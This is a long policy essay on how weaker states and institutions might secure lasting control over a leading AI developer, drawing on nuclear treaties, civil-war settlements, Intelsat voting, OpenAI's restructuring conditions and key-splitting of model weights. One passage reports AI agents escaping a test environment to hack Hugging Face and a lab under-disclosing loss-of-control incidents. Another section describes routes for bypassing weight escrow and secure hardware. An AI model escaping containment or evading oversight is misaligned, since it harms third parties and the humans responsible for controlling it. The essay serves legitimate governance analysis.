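The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American principles at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. According to the Department of Energy's *international control*, the American plan had failed by early 1947, and Soviet scientists were meanwhile working at top speed on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

Stalin might have rejected serious inspection whatever the order of steps, so the order alone may not explain the failure. Soviet leverage was also growing in 1946, so he lost little by refusing and waiting three years, an alternative that most weaker parties in AI lack. A country that cannot build a leading AI model, and whose leverage is shrinking, might sensibly accept terms that Stalin turned down. But China, which is much closer to the leader, may see its choice more as he did.

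### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1968 a large group of weaker states accepted roughly the order of steps that the Soviet Union had refused. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Article VI included no deadline, no inspections and no penalty for breaking that promise.

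Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, finds that non-nuclear states negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expected progress on disarmament but also wanted the treaty for their security, since it would keep their neighbours from getting the bomb. They were therefore unwilling to make it conditional on particular disarmament measures, which left Article VI, the disarmament clause, vague.

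They did keep one source of leverage. Washington and Moscow wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy, Switzerland and others objected to committing themselves permanently without better guarantees of disarmament. The two sides compromised on a 25-year term, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

The 1995 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference met in New York in April. Indonesia wanted rolling 25-year extensions of the treaty, and Venezuela wanted only five more years. Another option, which some delegates mistook for South Africa's official position, would have required a positive vote before each new period. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* explains that this appealed to states that wanted to keep pressing the nuclear powers over Article VI. On 11 May the conference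 instead extended the treaty indefinitely and unconditionally, without a vote.

The United States had worked hard for extension. It required a majority of all the treaty's members, so every absence in effect counted as a vote against. Only 84 of 140 members had attended the previous conference, in Geneva. Washington got the 1995 conference moved to New York, where more small states had missions, and the US Department of Energy paid for a delegate from Palau to come. In total, 174 countries took part. President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and to Mexico, which had just received an American-led financial rescue. The Soviet Union no longer existed, so a country that annoyed Washington had no rival superpower to turn to.

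In exchange, the non-nuclear states got the nuclear powers to agree to stronger reviews of the treaty every five years, a list of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these commitments was enforceable. The goals included a ban on nuclear tests, which countries signed in 1996 but which has never come into force, and a ban on producing material for bombs, on which negotiations have not begun. Miguel Marín-Bosch, the Mexican ambassador, said the world had "squandered a unique opportunity".

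Others think the deal was better than that. A contributor to the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* argues that making the treaty permanent let members agree on 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and an action plan in 2010. But these were more promises of the same kind, and Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference*, still lists the nuclear powers' failure to meet their Article VI obligations among the treaty's long-standing weaknesses. The American and Russian arsenals are much smaller than at their Cold War peak, but the two countries made most of those cuts through deals with each other.

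How much leverage the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995 depends on whether they could have used it. Letting the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse would have freed their neighbours to build bombs, and the United States held that the treaty would continue if the conference reached no decision. A chance to withhold consent that comes once in 25 years also resembles the rare revolutions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which are too infrequent to make an elite keep redistributing wealth. Renewal every five years might have worked better, though it would have made the ban on new nuclear states less certain. A weaker party negotiating a renewable AI agreement would face the same trade-off, and would be better placed if a failure to renew hurt the leader more than it hurt everyone else.

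The inspections survived the shift in power, but they bind the weaker states and do not cover the nuclear powers' arsenals. An AI treaty could easily turn out the same way if the leader's inspectors visited everyone else's data centres.

### Evidence from civil war settlements

Three nuclear cases are too few to establish a pattern, but political scientists have studied a similar problem in many negotiations to end civil wars.

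Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), compared how wars ended between 1940 and 1990. The parties settled 55% of wars between states by negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars. She attributes the difference to a commitment problem. Two countries that make peace can each keep an army and go back behind a border. After a civil war, the two sides have to live in one state, which usually means that at least one of them disarms. The other side can then break the agreement, and the disarmed side can no longer enforce the terms it won.

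Walter found that talks succeeded every time an outside power agreed to enforce the treaty, whatever the two sides' original goals, ideology or ethnicity. When no outside power agreed, talks usually failed. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992. It separates the decisions to negotiate, sign and carry out an agreement, and concludes that the two sides need guarantees of third-party protection while they demobilise and of a share of power in the first government after the war.

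A weaker party in AI would have trouble finding a third party to guarantee a deal, because a guarantor has to be strong enough to punish whoever cheats. If the leader is a state with a decisive strategic advantage, no one else is that strong. If the leader is a company, its home government could enforce the deal, but only for as long as it wanted to. The weaker party's remaining option is to secure a share of power.

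Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) examines 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. It counts how many of four kinds of power-sharing each settlement contained: political (such as guaranteed seats in government), military (such as places in a joint army), territorial (self-government for a region) and economic (a share of resources). After allowing for other differences between the wars, it finds that peace tended to last longer when a settlement contained more kinds of power-sharing. One possible reason is that a side that loses its cabinet seats still has some power if it has soldiers in the army. By the same reasoning, a weaker party might do better with several modest controls over AI that fail in different ways than with a single strong veto.

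Parties that agree to share power do not always do so, though. In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson studied which provisions parties carried out in peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Peace was more likely to last where the parties implemented military and territorial provisions, which are hard to concede. They found no such link for political power-sharing. The British case fits this pattern fairly well. Britain lost its veto in 1948 and kept its seats on the joint committee, but still got less information than it wanted. The Americans did, however, have to bargain for the uranium in British hands.

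*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* disputes Walter's claim that settlement requires forceful outside security guarantees, using wars in that region that ended by negotiation. If a few settlements held without a strong guarantor, weaker parties have more reason for hope, although the factions in those countries were far less unequal than the parties in the AI scenario might become.

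A more general difficulty is that nobody assigns guarantors or power-sharing to wars at random. Suppose 20 civil wars reach a draft agreement, and in ten of them both sides sincerely want peace. In those ten, the two sides invite a guarantor and keep their word, while in the others they refuse a guarantor and go back to fighting. Guarantors would then appear to succeed every time, even if they did nothing. The bias can also go the other way, if outside powers step in only where peace looks most fragile. Researchers had long credited guarantees with helping peace, but Dwyer (2017) pointed out in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about. Without knowing that, it is hard to say how much of the success the guarantees caused.

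The nuclear cases have their own selection problem, because historians write about famous bargains that went wrong. A leader that honours an agreement for decades leaves fewer records, and a demand that a weaker party considered but never made leaves almost none. Some agreements went better for weaker parties, including the one that governed the satellite organisation Intelsat, under which the United States gave up its voting majority. These cases can therefore show how promises fail, but not how often.

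These cases also include no example of the outcome the strategists fear most. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and during that time the United States still needed allies, bases and imported uranium. After Britain lost its veto, it still had time to build a bomb and negotiate again from a better position.

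## Access, ownership, votes and vetoes

Britain's wartime veto over the atomic bomb looked like a share of control, but it worked only as long as an American president chose to respect it. A weaker party bargaining over AI needs a way to spot that kind of weakness before it signs. Five questions help:

1. Does the change take effect now? A seat on a board that meets next month does. A seat on a council that governments will create once the AI exists does not.
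2. Can the weaker party check it now, while it still has the leverage to complain?
3. Can its holder use it without the leader's cooperation? Britain could refuse its consent, but only Americans could ground the aircraft.
4. Is it slow or costly to undo?
5. Does it still work after the leader's power has grown?

A lawyer or an engineer can apply the first four tests on the day of signing. The fifth requires a forecast, and hardly anything passes it with certainty. A concession that fails the fifth test can still be worth having if it passes the fourth. If the leader needs two years to dismantle an arrangement, others who can see the dismantling start have two years to respond.

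The tests distinguish a structural concession from three other things a leader might offer. Suppose a leader wants a country to keep supplying it with chipmaking machines. It could promise the country a tenth of its computing power once it has built superintelligence. It could make a payment, such as a tenth of this year's computing power, which is valuable but gives the country no control over what the leader does next year. Or it could post a bond by depositing $50 billion with a third country, which will pay the money to the supplier if the leader breaks its word.

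A bond, such as the escrow that Patell and Guest discuss, increases the penalty for betrayal without changing who controls AI. The veto in the earlier worked example also increased that penalty, but a bond deters less as the leader grows. A $50 billion bond is six months' revenue for a company that earns $100 billion a year, but less than two days' revenue for one that earns $10 trillion. A veto over what the leader trains or releases deprives it of whatever that training or release is worth at the time, so the penalty grows with the prize unless the leader finds a way around the veto. A bond is easier to agree on, though, because the leader can post one without giving foreigners a say in its decisions.

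### Guaranteed access

After the June 2026 cut-off, the obvious request for a dependent country was a guarantee of continued access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had already explained why that is hard to get. It compares four ways for countries outside the United States and China to obtain advanced AI: buying access to closed models, adopting models whose weights anyone can download, backing a national company, or building a model jointly. Buying access costs little at first and gives a country nearly the best systems, but the provider can restrict, degrade or end the service.

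Access passes the first test, since it starts as soon as the customer connects, but it only partly passes the second. A hospital can tell whether the service is running, but it can't easily tell whether it is getting the same model as an American hospital or one with some abilities removed. A contract could let customers compare the answers they get to a fixed set of questions. This would reveal a degraded version of a public model, but not a better model that the company kept for itself or its government.

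The results on the other three tests are poor because the leader runs the data centres and can switch the service off at once. A contract with the company does not bind the company's government, as the cut-off showed. Under Leicht's hosting proposal, the host could penalise the leader for breaking its promise by cutting the electricity, but it still couldn't run the model.

Downloadable models do better on the third and fourth tests, because a country runs its own copy. But the copy becomes outdated, and the developer can decide not to release the next model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for new models to be withheld as they become more dangerous. Licences can also limit use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, rules out most military applications.

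A country can still use access to earn money, train its own engineers and repair its software. But growing reliance on the leader's model weakens the country's position in the next negotiation. Abecassis and colleagues describe this as a choice between dependency and weakness, because a country that avoids foreign models may fall behind economically and militarily. A government that has to accept dependency for now would be wise to spend some of the gains on things it can keep.

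### Shares in the leading company

A country could instead buy part of the company. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and that investors worldwide be able to own shares in them. In its most detailed example, a single American company leads the field. Pension funds, private citizens and governments, including those the United States regards as rivals, buy its shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country.

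Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The company could restrict the other two to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allot the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. He offers the numbers only as illustrations, but a structure like this could give most of the profits to one group and most of the votes to another. If a company issued 990 one-vote shares and ten 1,000-vote shares, the ten would carry 91% of the votes. Foreigners who owned the other 990 would be entitled to 99% of the profits, but the holders of the ten could outvote them on every decision.

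The main attraction of this model is that most of it already exists. Courts already protect property, investors already buy shares, and no treaty is needed. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, although small groups hold the controlling stakes. Bostrom also argues that wide ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. He estimates the Gini coefficient of world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

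Shares take effect on purchase, and the owner can check them against a register and audited accounts. They also pay more when the company does well, without a new negotiation. They are weakest on the third test, because a government with 20% of the votes can be outvoted at every meeting. Even when it wins a vote, it relies on the company's managers to carry out the decision and on the host country's courts to compel them if they don't.

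Bostrom is more hopeful about the fourth test. He wants members of the political and economic elite, in America and abroad, to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to confiscate the company. That could deter a government from taking everyone's shares, but it would do less to stop measures aimed only at foreigners. The United States already reviews foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and Bostrom notes that it can restrict those investors' voting rights and access to information. The government could take away foreign owners' votes while letting them keep their dividends, or make them sell at a fair price. American shareholders would lose little either way, and might gain.

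Bostrom would have the American government commit not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Laws and treaties would make those commitments harder to drop, but they are still promises about what a stronger government will do later. He concedes that an American company would pay most of its taxes to the United States, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a project that governments own jointly.

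### How Intelsat shared votes

Intelsat, a jointly owned project of that kind, built the first global network of communications satellites. It shows how the United States shared control of a strategic technology while it was well ahead. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Members invested in the system and got a return on their money, satellite service, free access to technical information and the right to own their ground stations. COMSAT managed the network.

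Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat based each country's votes on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimates also included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American total. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. That share would fall as more countries joined, but the agreement guaranteed the country at least 50.5%, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone and block any proposal.

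Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European votes too. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, and the Americans could then go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could delay a launch contract, but it needed at least one of those three countries to block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

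The allies gained much more from the permanent agreement than from the interim one. The interim agreement obliged the United States to convene talks, which opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. The United States thus gave up its majority, and any member could check this from the voting figures. The new terms also created an assembly in which every country had one vote, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

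Forethought finds no substantial pressure from the allies behind the American decision to share the system. Washington committed to an international project before it consulted other countries or had a serious plan for how one would work. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which was likely to serve mainly rich countries. By the time the interim agreement was ready, COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite.

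The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They still had some influence over the terms, because they negotiated as a bloc and the Americans needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and accept ground stations on their territory. Even so, Intelsat is better evidence that a leader may share control for its own reasons than that weaker parties can make it do so.

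The parties in 1964 also expected the American technological lead to shrink, whereas AI strategists worry that the leader's advantage will grow. The Americans accepted less influence later in exchange for control over the early decisions, and the Europeans accepted poor terms at first because they were promised a renegotiation when they would be stronger. That promise was credible because the Europeans' ability to enforce it was growing. Forethought recognises that a country whose dominance in AI was increasing might be less willing to make the same trade. A weaker party should also be wary of it, since it would be renegotiating from a worse position.

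Rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat once they had regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its members lost little because they had alternatives by then. An AI arrangement that depended on the leader's own motives might end before its members had anything to replace it.

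### Counting votes in an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. Forethought presents it as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but the proposal is specific enough for readers to test how the voting would work.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to the supply of chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which in practice means those that do not train their own frontier models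 without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

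Whether the two-thirds vote is a check on the United States depends on who buys the 23%. If companies buy all of it, those 23 points carry no votes, and the United States has 52 of the remaining 77, which is just over two-thirds.

| Who buys the 23 points | American share of the votes | Further points the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of them | 52 of 100, or 52% | 14.7 |
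| Countries buy half | 52 of 88.5, or 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies buy all of them | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | None |

In the last row, the United States has just over two-thirds of the votes, and it would again need someone else's vote once other countries bought more than one of the 23 points. But the project would sell those points in stages, so the United States might have two-thirds alone at the beginning, when members would be choosing a company and agreeing on the AI's values. The table also assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, but the proposal is unclear on this. If the 10% carries no votes, the American share in the last row rises to 52 of 67, or 77.6%, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring it below two-thirds.

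When the United States has two-thirds of the votes, only the count of founding members restrains it. Two-thirds of nine is six, so it would need five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a major decision. New Zealand would count for as much as Germany. This is a stronger check than Intelsat's interim rules gave to any four countries, because it takes no account of their size and does not weaken after 60 days. (The United States could also block any major decision, since the others could never reach two-thirds without it.)

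The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that check. It requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions and does not mention a count of founders. Its list of major decisions is also longer and includes enforcing the treaty, amending it and excluding a would-be member. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could amend the treaty by itself. It could also keep its two-thirds by turning away countries that wanted to buy voting shares.

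This looks like a drafting slip, and negotiators could easily fix it. They could write the number of founders into the treaty and require the same number to approve any change to that clause. Intelsat's formula would also work. It required the American votes plus a further percentage, so the United States could never reach the threshold alone. The slip matters because a government that read only the summary would wrongly believe it had a veto until it tried to use it.

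Like Intelsat's founding agreement, the draft sets interim terms first and leaves permanent ones for later. Members would have to settle the permanent terms by 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the American lead was shrinking, but this project's members might do so just after the leader had stopped needing them. They would be safer if the interim terms stayed in force until enough founders agreed to replace them.

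Even a well-drafted voting rule can fail the third test, because people in a data centre have to carry out whatever the members decide. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought therefore wants the founders to hold parts of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches, so the value of the votes depends partly on whether these safeguards work.

### OpenAI's conditions

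A company should be easier to bind than a state, because courts can give it orders. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to be working for the benefit of humanity. But a mission statement binds a company only if someone outside the company can enforce it. In October 2025, two American states tried to get enforceable commitments from OpenAI.

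OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later wanted to restructure its business so that the nonprofit no longer oversaw it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could object. (Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).) Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general then negotiated conditions for months, while OpenAI still needed them not to object.

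California put its conditions into a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through special shares called Class N.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
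- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, in its mission or in the Class N rights.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

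The Class N shares give the nonprofit control that doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the nonprofit could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. Foreign investors in Bostrom's model, by contrast, could easily end up with a large stake and no control.

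These conditions took effect when the restructuring closed, and outsiders could confirm most of them from the company's filings. The Not For Private Gain campaign's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions by OpenAI and judges the result much better than the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, saw two "silver linings": the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, and the committee's power to halt deployments.

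The third test is harder to pass because largely the same people run the nonprofit and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, the nonprofit's board has 11 members, and for most of that year Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only one who was not also a director of the company. The agreement required a second such member within a year. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine people still sit on both boards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

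The agreement is also easier to undo than it appears, because it leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the Class N shares. The attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice, since this would change who controls the company, and could go to court. But the state has no veto, and most of the board members who would decide are also directors of the company that the shares restrain. The board has a financial reason to be lenient too, since restraining the company could make the nonprofit poorer. The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and much of that is presumably its stake in the company.

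In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The safety committee's power to halt a release could not stop the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee could also have demanded safeguards during development, but that power did not prevent the attack either.

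In November, the California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to control. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had promised the state regular meetings and timely information about its operations. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the accusation is true, that promise did not get the state what it needed when something went wrong.

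OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

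The states therefore kept some leverage after the deal, but the lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which were available without any agreement. Bonta, the California attorney general, also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). This less noticed condition may matter more, because it makes it harder for the company to move away from the officials who supervise it.

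New chances to bargain may also arise. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, days before news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. A company that wants to go public has reasons to settle with regulators. Foreign governments have no such opening under the 2025 agreement, because only California and OpenAI are parties to it. Only Delaware's voters can replace the state's attorney general, even if she legally represents all of humanity.

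### When the host government takes over

Shares, votes and board seats are rights over things that are mostly inside the leader's borders. If the American government decided that an AI project was vital to national security, it could send officials into the data centres, take over the company and remove the foreign directors. It might not have to go that far. In June 2026 it changed who could use Anthropic's models without taking any shares in the company.

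Bostrom takes this danger seriously. He points out that the American government can already force companies to give its orders priority, and that an AI company with enormous profits and few employees would make a tempting target. Arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading factories, and therefore jobs, across politically important districts. An AI company would have fewer jobs to spread, and voters might blame it for eliminating their own.

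Bostrom's remedies differ considerably in strength. Public pledges to respect the company's independence are promises, lobbying and wide share ownership make a seizure politically harder, and treaties and overseas holding companies make it legally harder. All of these help only while the government cares about voters, courts or its reputation abroad. Bostrom also suggests placing data centres and weights in other countries, and giving groups of countries a way to switch off data centres in the United States. Those measures reduce what a seizure would capture, so they could still matter to a government that had stopped caring about voters, courts and its reputation.

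How much leverage the other founders get from holding computing power or model weights depends on what the leader could replace. In Forethought's project, the United States could seize the half of the computing power on its own soil, and the other founders could respond by seizing theirs. That threat could deter the Americans if rebuilding what they had lost took two years, since they might fall behind China. It would do little to deter them if AI and robots could rebuild it in a few weeks. Spreading model weights across countries offers less protection, because a single complete copy in an American data centre would give the government the whole model. The other founders could still run the copies held abroad.

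The objection is decisive against purely legal rights if the leader is ready to break openly with its allies and no longer needs anything they have. Until then, a seizure would be risky. It would also be harder to hide than a company quietly giving foreign customers a worse model or a government letting a consultation lapse. If the United States expelled foreign directors while it still depended on Dutch machines and Japanese materials, the Netherlands and Japan would know at once that the agreement was over and could cut off those supplies. A board seat or a vote is worth most to a country that has decided in advance how it will respond to losing it.

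## Split weights, foreign data centres and models that refuse

The voting rules in Forethought's proposed AGI project rely on technical safeguards to stop the host government from taking over. The nine founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock unless six of them agreed, and their leaders would have access to kill switches. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". Davidson's fallback is an AI that refuses to help one country crush others.

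### Two kinds of weight escrow

Weight escrow means placing a copy of a model's weights, or parts of the key that unlocks them, with other parties under agreed conditions. A weaker party that holds a copy can run the model after the leader cuts it off, but cannot stop the leader from running the same model. Holding part of the key lets the weaker party help to stop the leader, though it may have no model to run itself.

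A deposited copy is useful only to a country with enough computers to run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about downloadable weights kept as a fallback. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run its downloadable model Kimi K3. The deposit would also have to be tested, because a leader could hand over an old or weakened model. The country could, for example, occasionally run the copy and compare its answers with those of the live service. Like a downloadable model, a deposited copy is hard for the leader to take back but loses value with each new model that the leader doesn't deposit.

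The leader's obvious objection is theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and spread an unrestricted version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few sites, and predicts that security able to withstand the most capable states will take many years. Keeping copies at nine depositories would give foreign spies more places to steal them from. Encrypting the copies reduces this risk, but someone still has to hold the key.

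### How to split a key

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret so that an agreed number of holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. For example, three governments could split the secret number 7 so that any two of them can recover it.

A straight line starts at 7 when x is 0 and has a random slope, here 3, so its formula is 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. When x is 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 10, 13 and 16, which leave remainders of 10, 2 and 5. Each of the three governments receives one of these remainders as its share.

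Any two of them can redraw the line. For the governments with 10 and 2, one step along the line goes from 10 to 2, a fall of 8, which modulo 11 is the same as a rise of 3. One step back from 10 is therefore 7, the secret. A government that has only the 10 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one slope that leads to 10. For example, a secret of 4 fits with a slope of 6, and a secret of 9 fits with a slope of 1.

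For six of nine founders, a curve with five random coefficients replaces the straight line. Six points fix the curve, and five points leave every secret possible. Each founder would hold one point, and the secret would be the short key that decrypts the weights, since splitting the enormous file itself would be clumsy. (Whoever draws the curve knows the secret, so the founders would want to create the key jointly, which cryptographers know how to do.)

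As with the founders' count on major decisions, any four of the eight founders other than the United States could keep the weights locked. But any six of those eight could unlock them without the United States, and if they had copies of the encrypted file and enough computers, they could run the model themselves. Washington might therefore insist that its own share always be necessary, and the others could then no longer run the model without its consent. The founders would also have to keep their shares safe, because if four of them lost theirs, nobody could use that encrypted copy again.

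The mathematics is mature. Commercial services already use threshold methods to guard the keys that authorise cryptocurrency payments, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The holders produce a signature together without anyone reassembling the key. Running an AI model on weights that nobody reassembles is much harder.

### Ways around the lock

The first opportunity to cheat comes during training, before the finished weights can be locked. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, so the chips need them in usable form throughout. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists training, running and fine-tuning a model among the operations that need direct access to the weights. It would isolate these operations in enclaves, each inside a single facility and with no direct network link to another enclave. This protects the weights from outside thieves,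 but it puts the whole model in one country during training. If that country is the leader, its officials could copy the weights before the founders receive their shares.

Another opportunity comes whenever the founders agree to use the model. Chips cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted weights, so the founders have to release the key to the machines that will run the model. From then on, whoever controls those machines may be able to read the complete weights from memory. Even if six governments debated the decision for months, the leader would need their agreement only once.

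A model can run without being assembled in one place. One way is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Allen and colleagues report that this takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours.

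*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster method, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next participant. At intervals, neighbouring participants scramble the weights where their layers meet, using a random transformation and its inverse. The two cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but layers that a thief copies before a scramble no longer fit layers copied after it. Scrambling every 30 seconds added only 3% to the model's response time.

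That test used models with about half a billion and one billion weights. The method also assumes that no participant controls more than a small fraction of the computers, but in Forethought's project the United States would have half. The founders could reserve some layers for machines outside the country, but the leader might train replacements for them. Long and colleagues estimate that a thief with mismatched layers would need at least 60% of the original training to make them work together. A country with plenty of chips might still choose to do this, because it could take less computing than training a new model.

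Splitting the weights fails if even one complete copy exists, and the founders cannot prove that none does. A leader without a complete copy can still train a successor outside the project, and then it no longer needs the locked model. Members of Forethought's project would agree not to do this, but others would have to notice if one did. If a successor takes a year to build, refusing to unlock the old model delays the leader by a year, and that delay shrinks as AI research speeds up.

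Together, these weaknesses make a veto easier to bypass. Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of success with each of four methods: copying the weights during training, extracting them during use, stealing a copy from elsewhere and building a successor. If the chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one method works. In the earlier example, a promise of 30 barely held when the leader had a 50% chance of bypassing the veto, so it would fail at 59%.

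### What secure hardware could add

Better chips could make it harder to extract the weights during use. With confidential computing, a chip keeps data encrypted under keys that the machine's operator does not have. It also issues a signed report of the software it has loaded, which others can check remotely. The founders could release their shares only to chips whose reports showed they were running the agreed software, so the leader could use the model without seeing its weights.

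This technology has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the memory and the links between chips were unprotected on Nvidia's H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the company's newer Blackwell chips protect the weights in both places. Allen and colleagues report that the protection slows a model with eight billion weights by under 7%, and a larger one by close to zero.

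But manufacturers designed these protections mainly against hostile software, and a leader that takes over a data centre has physical access to the machines. Allen and colleagues describe an attack called TEE.Fail, in which the attacker taps the connection between a processor and its memory. The attack exploits the fact that the encryption always turns the same data into the same scrambled text. They also cannot rule out that a chipmaker and a spy agency could together produce a valid certificate for a fake secure machine. The founders might then send their key shares straight to the agency. Nvidia is an American company, so allies worried about Washington would have to trust hardware that Washington could press Nvidia to compromise.

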